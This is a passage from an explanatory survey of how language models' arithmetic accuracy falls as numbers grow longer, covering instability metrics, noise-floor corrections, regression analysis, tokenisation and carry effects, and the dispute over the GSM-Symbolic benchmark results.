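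Instability, or INS, is the mean of |Δ_i|, the size of the change regardless of its direction. For *N* questions:

INS = (|Δ_1| + |Δ_2| + … + |Δ_N|) / *N*

Worst-tail degradation (WTD) is the mean fall in accuracy among the *K*% of questions where accuracy falls most. The researcher rounds the number of questions up to a whole number, averages their Δ_i and reverses the sign so that a fall counts as positive. Zhang and colleagues use the worst 10%.

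Here is an example with four questions:

| Question | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context | Δ_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 75% | +50 |
| B | 75% | 25% | −50 |
| C | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| D | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Average accuracy is 50% in both conditions, so the average change is 0. INS is (50 + 50 + 0 + 0) / 4, or 25 points. The worst quarter is question B alone, so WTD for that quarter is 50 points. The worst half also includes one of the unchanged questions, which lowers WTD to 25 points.

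INS can still miss some instability. If one context raises accuracy on a question by 50 points and another lowers it by 50, their average effect is zero and the question adds nothing to INS. A model that gets almost everything wrong has little accuracy to lose, so its WTD will be low however unreliable it is. Both scores make sense only alongside the model's accuracy without context.

A more serious problem is that INS is usually positive even when context has no effect. Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so a model may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose it has a 50% chance of being right, with or without context. If a researcher asks once in each condition, the two results will differ half the time, so the expected value of |Δ_i| is 50 points. With 20 attempts in each condition, it is still about 12.5 points. These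 chance differences are positive as often as negative, so they cancel in the average change, but not in INS, which ignores their signs. They also distort WTD, because the worst 10% of questions will include many whose scores fell only by chance.

Zhang and colleagues estimate this noise floor by resampling the answers that the model gave without context. In their main experiments they had 20 such answers to each question, plus two answers with each of ten contexts. The procedure has four steps:

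1. For each question, draw 20 answers at random from the 20 no-context answers, putting each one back before the next draw, and treat them as a pretend baseline.
2. Draw ten pretend context groups of two answers each from the same 20.
3. Compute INS and WTD from the pretend data.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times and average the results.

Every pretend answer comes from the no-context condition, so any instability in the pretend data is due to chance. The researchers subtract the average of this instability, the noise floor, from the observed score. The correction can be large. For GPT-5.5 on one benchmark, subtracting a noise floor of 2.2 points from an observed INS of 4.6 left 2.4.

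Zhang and colleagues caution that the corrected score is a biased estimate of the effect of context, partly because noise inflates |Δ_i| most when the true change is zero. If the true change is −50 points, chance makes the measured fall too large about as often as too small, so there is little inflation. Subtracting the full noise floor then removes too much.

They offer a second method for WTD. They split the answers in half at random, use one half to identify the worst-affected questions, and measure the fall with the other half. A question that looked badly affected in the first half only by chance will tend to return to normal in the second. They repeat this over 200 random splits and average the results. The researchers can read the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, instead of sampling answers, when the questions are multiple-choice and the model runs on their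 own computers.

### A model that separates number size from other changes

Suppose a model does worse on new versions of a set of questions, but the new versions also have slightly larger numbers. Długosz and colleagues try to separate the two with a mixed-effects model, a regression that allows each template its own difficulty. In the usual shorthand, it reads:

Correct ~ Variant + γ_c + (1|Id)

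Written out as an equation, it is:

log-odds of a correct answer = β₀ + β₁ × Variant + β₂ × γ_c + *u*

Correct is 1 if the language model answered correctly and 0 if not. The symbol ~ means the terms on the right predict the one on the left. The shorthand leaves out β₀, the log-odds of a correct answer to a base question with an average γ and a template of average difficulty.

Variant is 0 for a base question and 1 for a version made from the template. Its coefficient β₁ is the log-odds of a correct answer on a variant minus the log-odds on a base question when γ is the same. If β₁ is −0.2, the odds of a correct answer are about 18% lower on the variants.

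γ measures how much number there is in a question. It is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all the integers written in digits:

γ = log₁₀(*n*₁) + log₁₀(*n*₂) + …

Making a number ten times larger adds one digit and raises γ by 1. The original library question has γ = log₁₀(46) + log₁₀(27) + log₁₀(35), or about 4.6. The version with 46,183, 27,459 and 35,726 has γ of about 13.7, because each of the three numbers has three more digits. Długosz and colleagues ignore fractions and numbers written as words, so "nine of the new books" adds nothing, whereas "9 of the new books" would add 0.95. They treat zero as 1, which also adds nothing, and drop minus signs.

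γ_c is γ minus its mean over all the questions. This centring leaves β₁ and β₂ unchanged and only makes β₀ easier to interpret, since otherwise β₀ would describe a question with a γ of zero. The coefficient β₂ is the change in log-odds when one number gains one digit. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 95% to 60% when every number gained three digits. If the question has three numbers, γ rises by 9 and the log-odds fall by 2.54, so β₂ is about −0.28.

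The term (1|Id), where Id is the template's number, gives each template its own starting point, *u* in the equation. All versions of the library question share one value of *u*. Without this term, the regression would treat 50 versions of that question as 50 unrelated questions. If the question is easy for a model, the model will probably solve most versions, and the analyst would be far too confident about how it does on other problems. The regression assumes that the values of *u* follow a bell curve around zero and estimates their spread.

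To see whether number size explains a drop, Długosz and colleagues fit the regression with and without γ_c and compare the values of β₁. They repeat each fit on 2,000 random samples of templates and use the spread of the estimates to judge significance. Each sample includes or excludes all versions of a template together, so the versions are never treated as independent evidence. If β₁ is significant without γ_c but not with it, number size may account for the drop. The size of β₁ also matters, because an estimate can lose significance just by becoming less precise.

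The comparison works only if base questions and variants overlap in γ. If every base question had two-digit numbers and every variant had five-digit numbers, Variant and γ_c would rise together, and the regression could barely separate their effects. This is another reason to include the original values in the ranges.

γ is a rough measure. Długosz and colleagues point out that it takes no account of carries, fractions, decimals or the way a model splits numbers into tokens. It also rises with the number of integers in a question, so eight two-digit numbers can give about the same γ as three five-digit ones. An analyst who cares only about digit count can subtract each template's own mean from γ instead of the overall mean, so that β₂ depends only on differences between versions of the same question.

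The same kind of regression works for the two-by-two design. The analyst replaces Variant and γ_c with terms for long numbers, the distractor and their product, and keeps (1|Id). The coefficient of the product is the interaction in log-odds. For a single template with the invented results of 90%, 75%, 75% and 50%, it would be zero.

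## How digit count affects accuracy, and why

Language models make more mistakes as numbers get longer, but the size of the effect depends on the model and on how it answers. In a 2024 test that required immediate answers, GPT-4o got about half its sums wrong when adding seven-digit decimals. One of the strongest models of 2026 usually adds numbers with hundreds of digits correctly. Most of the extra mistakes are calculation errors, although weaker models also become more likely to choose the wrong method.

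### Arithmetic without a story

In *Number Cookbook* (2024), Yang, Hu and colleagues tested models on 17 basic tasks, such as adding, comparing and rounding numbers. They generated 1,000 questions for each task at each length and told the models to answer without working or tools. When GPT-4o added whole numbers, it scored nearly 100% in the shortest of four length bands, 80% in the second, about 40% in the third and 15% in the longest. The longest band covers 15 to 20 digits for the harder tasks and 61 to 100 for the easier ones. With decimals, GPT-4o scored 78% at five digits, 66% at six and 49% at seven.

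GPT-4o's wrong answers to the whole-number sums usually had about the right number of digits, but more of those digits were wrong as the numbers grew. A larger model did not necessarily do better than a smaller one from the same family. For example, GPT-4o and the cheaper GPT-4o mini had nearly the same scores on most tasks.

A longer sum has more columns, and usually more carries as well. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the blog of a machine-learning conference, tries to separate the two. Its authors gave two small models questions such as "What is 147 + 562?" and fitted a regression to 3,067 answers from each, with the total number of digits and the number of carries as predictors. The published coefficients imply these accuracies:

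| Sum | Llama 3 8B | Phi-3.5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit numbers, no carries | 99.7% | 94.9% |
| Five-digit numbers, no carries | 96.0% | 79.8% |
| Five-digit numbers, three carries | 92.7% | 78.7% |

Adding digits lowers accuracy in both models even when the number of carries stays the same. The post concludes that additional carries also lower accuracy, but its results support this only for Llama, where each carry cuts the odds of a right answer by about 19%. For Phi the estimate is 2%, which is well within the range of chance.

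Newer models have the same weakness when they answer briefly. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested widely used models by asking for the sum of two numbers, with the instruction "Write just the answer." A response counted as correct if any number in it was right. Even with this lenient scoring, most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, and accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew. The one exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro when it could run code.

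*Numeracy in Large Language Models* reports results for three newer model families on the Number Cookbook tasks. Gemini 3 appears twice because users can set how much reasoning it does before answering.

| Model | Shorter numbers | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3, minimal thinking | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high thinking | 86.4% | 85.0% |

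These figures need some caution because they average over many tasks, including fractions and scientific notation, and the survey doesn't define the boundary between shorter and longer numbers. In the survey, Gemini 3 with minimal thinking also scored only 26.4% on a set of easy word problems, which is so low that there may have been an error in the testing or marking. Still, the two Gemini settings use the same model and the same questions, and almost all of the fall in accuracy disappears with more thinking.

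The best recent result is much higher. *Sketchpad* (2026) compares models on 220 problems, 20 at each length, under a plan registered in advance. The problems were sums of numbers with 10 to 1,000 digits and products of numbers with 2 to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 217 correctly. Its three errors were on sums of 300-digit and 1,000-digit numbers, and the wrong answers looked just like the right ones.

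The 300-digit and 1,000-digit sums contain 26,000 columns in total. If each of the three errors began with a single slip, GPT-6.1 Sol slipped about once in every 8,700 columns. However, 20 problems per length is a small sample, and a model with a true accuracy of 86% would get all 20 right about one time in 20.

### Long numbers in word problems

School problems tend to get harder in several ways at once, so it is hard to isolate the effect of long numbers. For *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) collected about 1,700 problems in Bangla from school materials for grades six to eight. They labelled each problem with the digit count of the longest number in the problem or its answer, and told five models to give only the answer.

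All five models were less accurate on problems with longer numbers. DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 scored above 80% on problems with up to two digits. On five-digit problems, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with about 75%, and GPT-4 did worst with 58%.

But the five-digit problems were different questions from the two-digit ones, not the same questions with larger numbers. Grade-six problems averaged 1.4 digits and 1.7 steps, while grade-eight problems averaged 2.3 digits and 2.2 steps. Every model scored above 70% on problems with one or two steps and below 50% on those with four or more. Some of the drop in accuracy that Prama and colleagues found as digit count rose may therefore come from harder problems.

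Shrestha, Kim and Ross (2025), in *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used matched variants instead. They chose 100 GSM8K questions that had only one-digit and two-digit numbers and needed no division, and turned them into templates with a tool called GSM-Ranges. At the first of the tool's six levels, each new number has as many digits as the one it replaces. Level 2 uses numbers from 100 to 1,000, and the range rises tenfold with each level, so level 6 uses numbers from one million to ten million. In contrast, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) kept numbers close to the originals because it focused less on arithmetic.

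When a question involved multiplication, Shrestha and colleagues enlarged only one of the numbers being multiplied, to keep the answers manageable. They made 50 variants of each question at each level, so nine models each answered 5,000 questions per level, writing out their working. A tenth, the reasoning model o3-mini, answered 100 per level.

The researchers also separated errors of logic from errors of calculation. When a final answer was wrong, they had GPT-4o translate the model's working into a program that followed the same steps but left the arithmetic to the computer. If the program gave the right answer, the model had used a valid method and had only miscalculated or miscopied a number. Otherwise, they counted the mistake as an error of logic. They checked 200 of these classifications by hand and agreed with 197.

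| Model | Logic errors, level 1 | Logic errors, level 6 | Calculation and copying errors, level 1 | Calculation and copying errors, level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 24.3% | 38.5% | 3.6% | 37.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 14.5% | 19.4% | 1.9% | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.5% | 17.3% | 0.5% | 38.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.1% | 5.3% | 0.1% | 5.2% |
| o3-mini | 5% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

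Calculation and copying mistakes account for most of the added errors in all nine main models. For Llama 3.2 3B, they account for 67 of the 72 points it lost between levels 1 and 6. The table understates these mistakes, because a response that contains both a logic error and a calculation or copying mistake counts as a logic error.

The rise in logic errors is more surprising, since the method for solving the questions is the same at every level. It reached 14 points for Gemma 2 2B, which is far too large for grading mistakes to explain. The level 6 questions are absurd, so a model might reinterpret the story instead of calculating with it. In one, Judy teaches 3,124,213 dance classes every weekday. GPT-4o and o3-mini had almost the same rate of logic errors at level 6 as at level 1, so the problem seems mainly to affect small or older models.

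Shrestha and colleagues also retested calculations that the models had got wrong in word problems, this time without the story. The models did much better, and the researchers inferred that surrounding words make arithmetic harder. This may be true, but they retested only these calculations, and the models would probably have got some of them right under any new prompt. A fair comparison would also retest the calculations that the models had got right, to see how many they get wrong without the story.

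### How tokens split a number

GPT-4 and Llama 3 read long numbers in groups of up to three digits, starting from the left. People also group digits in threes, but they start from the right, so that each group holds thousands, millions and so on. The two ways of grouping give different results for a seven-digit sum:

| Grouping | First number | Second number | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the right | 7 618 352 | 5 745 917 | 13 364 269 |
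| From the left | 761 835 2 | 574 591 7 | 133 642 69 |

When digits are grouped in threes from the right, each group in the answer comes from the two groups in the same position, plus any carry. In 7,618,352 + 5,745,917 = 13,364,269, for example, the last groups are 352 and 917, which add to 1,269 and give 269 with a carry of 1. When digits are grouped from the left, the same numbers split into 761 835 2 and 574 591 7, and the answer splits into 133 642 69. The answer has one more digit than the numbers being added, so its groups shift by one place. To produce 642, a model needs the last digit of 761 and 574 and the first two digits of 835 and 591. Groups from the left also fail to line up when one number in a sum is longer than the other.

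According to Yang, Hu and colleagues, Singh and Strouse found in 2024 that simply grouping digits from the right could improve the performance of Llama 3 and GPT-4. At least some of the errors must therefore have come from how the digits were grouped.

Smaller groups may be better still. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained models with 900 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, on arithmetic with one to eight digits. Some models read one digit at a time, and others read groups of two or three digits, counted from the right. The one-digit models did best, both on the lengths they were trained on and on longer numbers. A likely reason is that a model with larger groups has far more to learn, since there are 100 ways to pair two single digits but a million ways to pair two groups of three.

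However, tokenisation can't be the whole explanation. Phi-3.5 mini reads one digit at a time and Llama 3 8B reads up to three, yet Llama did better in the addition experiment.

Models also have trouble tracking the positions of digits. Yang, Hu and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the digit at a given position in a number. For the longest numbers, it was right about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. This difficulty makes addition harder, because the model has to add digits in matching positions.

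### Carries move left while the answer moves right

Someone adding on paper starts with the units and passes each carry to the left. A model normally writes the leftmost digit first, even though that digit can depend on a carry from the columns to its right. This usually matters little because a carry rarely travels far. A column passes on a carry from its right only if its own two digits add up to exactly 9, which happens in about one column in ten when the digits are random.

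Sometimes, though, the first digit of a sum depends on the last digits of the numbers being added. The sum 45,678 + 54,321 is 99,999, but raising the second number by one gives 100,000. A model that has to write the answer directly must work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything.

Multiplication makes this worse because every digit of one number combines with every digit of the other. *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily* (Gambardella, Iwasawa and Matsuo, 2024) gives an extreme example. The square of 31,622,776,601,683,793,319 begins with a 9, while the square of the next whole number begins with a 1.

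Researchers asked Llama 2 and Mistral, two families of open-weight models, to multiply numbers without writing out intermediate steps. For 592 × 392, which is 232,064, Llama 2 assigned a high probability to the correct first digit but usually got the last digit wrong, even though 2 × 2 is enough to find it. Across ten products of five-digit numbers, the larger of two versions of Llama 2 gave the correct first digit an average probability of 86% and the correct last digit only 13%.

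Gambardella and colleagues suspect that the models were rounding. Rounding the factors to 600 and 400, for example, gives 240,000, which has the right first digit but doesn't help find the last digit. They didn't look inside the models to confirm this, but the pattern is the opposite of what schoolbook multiplication would produce, since a person using that method finds the last digit first.

The models also did better on the last digit when the researchers supplied all the earlier ones. For Llama 2, the probability of the correct last digit rose from 13% to 43%. Calculating the last digit doesn't require the earlier ones, so a model with a reliable method for it would not have needed them.

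### Small errors accumulate

Longer calculations give a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it will complete 9 steps without an error 91% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. The number of steps in a multiplication grows quickly with the number of digits. The system in *Sketchpad* takes 56 steps to multiply 74,829 by 6,153, and at 99% accuracy per step it would get the answer right only 57% of the time.

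By the same reasoning, a model must make no more than about one error per 19,500 columns to get 95% of 1,000-digit sums right.

Reasoning models also seem to accumulate errors. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave models tasks that become more tedious without becoming conceptually harder. One was to count how often each word on a list occurred in a paragraph. The reasoning model o1 scored at least 95% on short paragraphs, but below 40% when the paragraphs were over ten times as long and the list had three or more words. Malek and colleagues think small errors at each step explain much of this drop, though longer texts also make it easier to overlook something.

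In practice, the steps are not fully independent. A model that writes out its working may correct an earlier mistake, so accuracy can fall more slowly than the simple calculation predicts. Accuracy can also fall faster, because a wrong digit early in an answer can cause errors in later digits.

### Long numbers are rare in training text

A model can memorise sums that appear often in its training data. A large training set might contain most of the 8,100 possible pairs of two-digit numbers, but it will contain few of the 8.1 billion pairs of five-digit numbers, so the model needs a general method for the rest.

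Shrestha and colleagues found that numbers below 1,000 make up 94.9% of the values in GSM8K and 98.0% in MATH, a set of competition problems. A model trained on a similar mix would see few long numbers. In their experiment, logic errors generally rose more between levels 1 and 3 than between levels 3 and 6. They suggest that numbers beyond a certain size may all be about equally unfamiliar. This is a conjecture, since nobody outside the companies that make these models knows exactly what they were trained on.

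There is better evidence that practice helps. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B further on their tasks, with 100,000 examples available for each task and length. It then scored 74% when adding seven-digit decimals, compared with 49% for GPT-4o, a much stronger model in general. The extra training helped little with some other tasks, such as those about individual digits.

### What helps, and how much

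Writing out the working helps because a model can handle one column at a time and write down each carry. Yang, Hu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a written procedure step by step, and the model then added five- and six-digit decimals without error. On a harder task, finding the remainder after a division, it scored 67% with six-digit numbers, while GPT-4o scored 1% without working.

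The procedure took about 17 times as long as a direct answer. It also used so many tokens that adding seven-digit decimals exceeded the researchers' limit of 2,000. A higher limit would have allowed longer numbers but required more computation.

Reasoning models also use more tokens when numbers are larger. o3-mini used an average of 288 tokens per question at level 1 of GSM-Ranges and 580 at level 6, partly because larger numbers take up more tokens. In *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, Gemini 3 used 21 times as many tokens with high thinking as with minimal thinking. High thinking raised its accuracy on longer numbers by 29 points for calculations and other procedures, but by only 9 points for tasks such as comparing numbers or changing their format. Extra reasoning can't easily correct a number that the model misread at the start.

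A calculator or a program removes calculation errors. GSM-Ranges shows roughly how much this helps, because the translation into code is like giving the model a calculator afterwards. At level 6, Llama 3.2 3B got 12% of the questions right by itself, and would have got 81% right with its calculation and copying errors corrected. The remaining 19% were errors of logic, which a calculator can't fix.

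A calculator can't fix a miscopied number either. In a sample of 100 level 6 responses from Qwen 2.5 7B, Shrestha and colleagues found four with copying errors, the kind that turns 1,337,042 into 13,337,042. GPT-4o could correct these during translation because it had a list of the original numbers, which an ordinary calculator wouldn't have.

Other remedies change how a model represents numbers. One is to write them backwards, so that the units come first and carries move in the same direction as the writing. Another is to add leading zeros so that all the numbers have the same length. Yang, Hu and colleagues found that both helped small models, trained from scratch, to add longer numbers. The two methods worked about equally well, so the researchers think that writing numbers backwards helps mainly by lining up the digits, and that easier carrying contributes little.

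More radical designs don't group digits at all. xVal uses the same token for every number and scales the token's internal representation by the number's value. This suits scientific measurements but makes it hard to recover exact digits. BitTokens represents each number in the binary format computers use for decimals. The common 64-bit version of that format can't represent every whole number above about nine quadrillion, so a design based on it could not compute 20-digit sums exactly without splitting the numbers up.

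Most of these changes are practical only when training a new model. When Yang, Hu and colleagues changed the tokenizer or number format of an existing model, they disrupted what it had learned and its performance fell. Someone using an existing model will usually get better results by letting it write out its working or run code.

In *Sketchpad*, a small model carries out long arithmetic as a sequence of tiny steps. Without using an outside calculator, the system answered all 220 problems in the comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol.

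### A missing method, or slips in a known one

A fall in accuracy with digit count could mean that a model has no general method for adding, or that it has one but sometimes makes mistakes when using it. A model without a general method may fail badly on a kind of number missing from the benchmark, while occasional mistakes in using a method will be scattered and easier to catch by asking the same question twice.

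A network can learn a fully general method. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a network with only 321 parameters that learned to multiply by training on numbers of two to six binary digits. It made no errors in tests with numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. Smaller versions sometimes failed to learn the rule. With 81 parameters, seven of ten training runs failed, five of them because the carries were misaligned.

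GPT-4o added five-digit decimals correctly 78% of the time. If its errors were slips, equally likely on every digit, it should have scored about 74% at six digits and 71% at seven, but it scored 66% and 49%. So either it slipped more often per digit as the numbers got longer, or it was using a method that works less well for longer numbers.

A model's accuracy can fall at the expected rate as numbers get longer even if its method is wrong. For example, a model might decide whether to carry by looking only at the next two columns to the right. If the digits in each of those columns add up to 9, it can't tell whether a carry is coming and assumes that there is none. On random sums, this model would be right about 99% of the time with five digits and 64% with 100 digits. Its accuracy would fall smoothly, as if it were using a sound method and making occasional slips.

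A tester can expose it by keeping the digit count fixed and varying how far a carry has to travel:

| Sum | Columns that pass the carry on | Right answer | Imagined model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,618 + 54,322 | 0 | 99,940 | 99,940 |
| 45,578 + 54,322 | 1 | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| 44,678 + 54,322 | 2 | 99,000 | 98,000 |
| 45,678 + 54,322 | 4 | 100,000 | 99,000 |

The imagined model is always right when the carry passes through at most one column and always wrong otherwise. A model that uses the right method but sometimes slips would make some errors in every row, and would often give a different answer on a second attempt. Taking the most common of several answers would correct many of this second model's mistakes, but none of the imagined model's.

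Repeated attempts can also show whether a model can find the right method for a word problem. Shrestha and colleagues gave four models up to 48 attempts at each of 100 questions per level. On a single attempt, Gemma 2 2B used correct logic on 74% of the questions at level 1 and 59% at level 6. With 48 attempts, it used correct logic at least once on 92% of the questions at level 1 and 94% at level 6. Larger numbers evidently made the model less likely to use the right method, but it could still find it. This standard is generous, though, because a model with only a 6% chance of finding the right method on each attempt has about a 95% chance of finding it at least once in 48.

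Another approach is to tell the model which method to use. One prompt in *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) asks for 7,869 × 85,201,343,475,254,159,272 and tells the model to multiply the longer number by each digit of the shorter one, list the four results with the right number of zeros, and add them up. If accuracy rises sharply with these instructions, the model could carry out the steps but wasn't using them without being told. If accuracy barely changes, the listed results show whether the errors arise in the multiplications, the placing of the zeros or the final addition.

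## What changing the numbers in GSM8K showed, and the dispute over it

In October 2024, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, most of them at Apple, released *GSM-Symbolic*, which tested language models on GSM8K questions with the names and numbers changed. Most models did worse on the new versions, and the researchers concluded that language models do not reason formally. Later analyses support a weaker claim. Small models of that period probably lost about five points, but the larger numbers in the new questions may explain part of the loss, and the strongest models lost 3.3 points at most.

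### Fifty new versions of 100 questions

The researchers picked 100 GSM8K test questions at random, turned each into a template and generated 50 variants from each template. They arranged the 5,000 variants into 50 sets, each with one variant of every question, so every model had 50 scores to compare with its score on the originals. Each prompt included eight solved examples before the question, and the models wrote out their working. All the models except o1-mini and o1-preview used greedy decoding, which means always choosing the most likely next token, so that the same prompt gives the same answer. Those two models did not offer this setting.

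There were 25 models, 21 of them open-weight with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four from OpenAI. Here are some of the results that *GSM-Symbolic* reports for these 2024 models:

| Model | 100 original questions | Average over 50 sets of variants | Standard deviation between sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 3.6 points |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 3.5 points |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87% | 79.1% | 3.0 points |
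| Phi-3.5 mini | 88% | 82.1% | 3.4 points |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74% | 74.6% | 2.9 points |
| GPT-4o mini | 95% | 91.7% | 2.0 points |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 1.9 points |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 1.6 points |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 1.8 points |

In the full table, 22 of the 25 models scored lower on the variants. Scores also varied from set to set. Phi-3.5 mini scored about 15 points higher on its best set than on its worst.

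When only the names changed, most models stayed close to their original scores. Changing only the numbers lowered the scores and made them vary more, and changing both lowered them further. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that models match a question to similar ones in their training data instead of working it out. One of their two other kinds of evidence was GSM-NoOp, a set of questions with irrelevant clauses. The often-quoted fall of up to 65% comes from that set, not from changing the numbers.

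The other was a set of harder questions. One original asks for the cost of a 60-minute phone call when the price per minute drops after ten minutes. A harder version adds a second price drop, and the hardest also adds a discount on large bills. Gemma 2 9B Instruct scored 79.1% on the ordinary variants, 68.1% with one added clause and 41.8% with two. o1-preview scored 92.7%, 95.4% and 94.0% on the same three sets. The added clauses change how the problem is solved, so these results measure the effect of difficulty rather than of a nuisance feature.

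Some figures in the published table look like copying errors. The table lists seven models in both a base version and a version trained further to follow instructions, and in five of these pairs the two versions have exactly the same score on the variants. As a result, the base version of Llama 3 8B appears to rise from 61% on the originals to 74.6% on the variants, the largest rise in the table, and the base version of Gemma 7B appears to fall from 50% to 25.6%, the largest fall. When Długosz and colleagues reran both models, Llama 3 8B fell from 55% to 47.4% and Gemma 7B stayed at about 48%.

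### How much variation to expect from chance

Desi Ivanova, Ilija Ilievski and Momchil Konstantinov wrote the ICLR Blogposts article that contains the addition experiment mainly as a critique of *GSM-Symbolic*. They argued that the variation between sets is unsurprising. If a model has an 82.1% chance of solving each question, independently of the others, the number it solves in a set of 100 has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.821 × 0.179), or about 3.8. Phi-3.5 mini's actual standard deviation was 3.4. It was probably lower because some questions are so easy or so hard for a model that the result hardly ever changes.

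The gap between the best and worst sets is also roughly what chance would produce. Among 50 scores that follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest usually differ by about 4.5 standard deviations. For Phi-3.5 mini that is 15 points, the same as the observed gap.

Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that scores varied more on the harder questions, and read this as a sign that pattern-matching had become more difficult. Ivanova and colleagues pointed out that chance variation is greatest when accuracy is 50%, so it should grow as a model's accuracy falls towards that level. For Gemma 2 9B Instruct, the simple formula for chance variation predicts a standard deviation of 4.1 points on the ordinary variants and 4.9 on the hardest ones. The reported figures were 3.0 and 6.0, so chance explains the direction of the change but perhaps not all of its size.

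The two teams also disagreed about whether the fall in average accuracy was significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues compared the average of the 50 set scores with the score on the originals, which they treated as exact. Phi-3.5 mini's average of 82.1% has a standard error of only 0.5 points, so by this test the gap of 5.9 points is highly significant. But its 88% on the originals comes from just 100 questions. If we treat the originals as a 51st set, 88% is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, which is high but not extraordinary.

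Ivanova and colleagues used Fisher's exact test instead, which allows for the uncertainty in both scores. Only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants: Phi-2, Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and Gemma 7B. One, Llama 3 8B, did significantly better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B both depend on the suspicious figures in the table, which leaves only Phi-2 and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 with significant differences.

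They then tested whether the models as a group tended to do worse. Related models often fail on the same questions, so they picked two groups of seven less closely related models, one with the largest model from each family and one with the smallest. The two-sided p-values were 0.047 and 0.078, which is weak evidence of a general fall in performance.

### Sophie's toys

*GSM-Symbolic* prints only one template in full, and the numbers in it are larger than in the original question. Sophie has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. She buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 62 toys. The question is how many balls were in the tube, and the answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9), or 14.

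Ivanova and colleagues noticed that the template could never produce this question, and proposed ranges that could:

| Quantity | Original value | Published range | Proposed range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building blocks | 31 | 5 to 100 | 4 to 40 |
| Stuffed animals | 8 | 5 to 100 | 1 to 20 |
| Stacking rings | 9 | 5 to 100 | 1 to 20 |
| Bouncy balls | 14 | 85 to 200 | 4 to 40 |
| Total | 62 | 100 to 500 | 10 to 100 |

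Mirzadeh and colleagues reported checking that the original values met each template's conditions. Either the check did not cover the ranges, or the printed template differs from the one they used.

To estimate how much the larger numbers matter, Ivanova and colleagues used the regression from their addition experiment. They treated the problem as three additions, assuming that the final subtraction is as hard as an addition. They then drew 512 examples from each set of ranges and averaged the predicted chances of success:

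| Calculation | Published ranges | Proposed ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks + animals | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Adding the rings | 94.1% | 95.4% |
| Adding the balls | 92.0% | 95.0% |
| All three correct | 82.1% | 86.6% |

The last row is roughly the product of the three above it, since 0.949 × 0.941 × 0.920 is about 0.82. A model that always chose the right operations would score 4.5 points lower with the published ranges, just from miscalculating more often. Phi-3.5 mini's score actually fell by 5.9 points across all 100 questions. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is better at addition, the same calculation gives 98.2% and 99.0%, a difference of 0.8 points.

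The estimate for Phi-3.5 mini is probably too high. It comes from one template and from sums given to the model without a story. If the model failed 13% of the time on three small additions, it could hardly have scored 88% on the original problems, many of which take more than three steps. It must have calculated more reliably when it wrote out its working.

*GSM-Symbolic* measured calculation errors more directly for another model, Gemma 2 9B Instruct, by checking the equations in its solutions. On GSM8K, 98.9% of the equations were correct, compared with 98.3% on the variants. If a solution had four equations and errors were independent, all four would be correct 95.7% of the time on GSM8K and 93.4% on the variants. By this estimate, miscalculation explains about two of the eight points that Gemma lost.

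### The original team's reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues replied to the critique in a later version of their paper. They accepted that their results are not significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions, and that they should have explained their own assumptions more clearly. But they rejected the idea that a model has some fixed chance of solving each question. They gave the example of a pupil who knows grade-school maths but no high-school maths, and who would score 50% on any test with ten questions of each kind. In their view, someone will either always solve a question or always fail it, depending on whether they truly understand it, whatever names it contains.

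Gemma 2 9B solved some of the original questions but failed on versions that changed only the names.

This is a good argument about names. A new name adds no arithmetic, and with greedy decoding the same text always gets the same answer, so the name itself must have made the difference. Whether Gemma answered correctly therefore sometimes depended on something irrelevant. But the argument doesn't show that accuracy falls when the numbers change, which was the more prominent claim. It also sets a standard that people may not meet. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people with scratch paper vary very little on such simple questions, though they tested no people.

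*Fragile Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that suits this view of reasoning. It uses 341 pairs of GSM8K questions that differ only in names and 336 that differ only in how a number is written, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". The test counts flips, which are pairs where the model gets the original right and the variant wrong. Researchers who use this score should also report how often the reverse happens. If a model can only just solve a question, a trivial change may turn a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right, and counting only the first kind of change would make this look like a loss of accuracy.

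### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues reran 20 of the open-weight models, which gave them a result for every question. They could therefore match each variant with its original, and they used this pairing in their mixed-effects model. Ivanova and colleagues could not match them because they had only the published averages.

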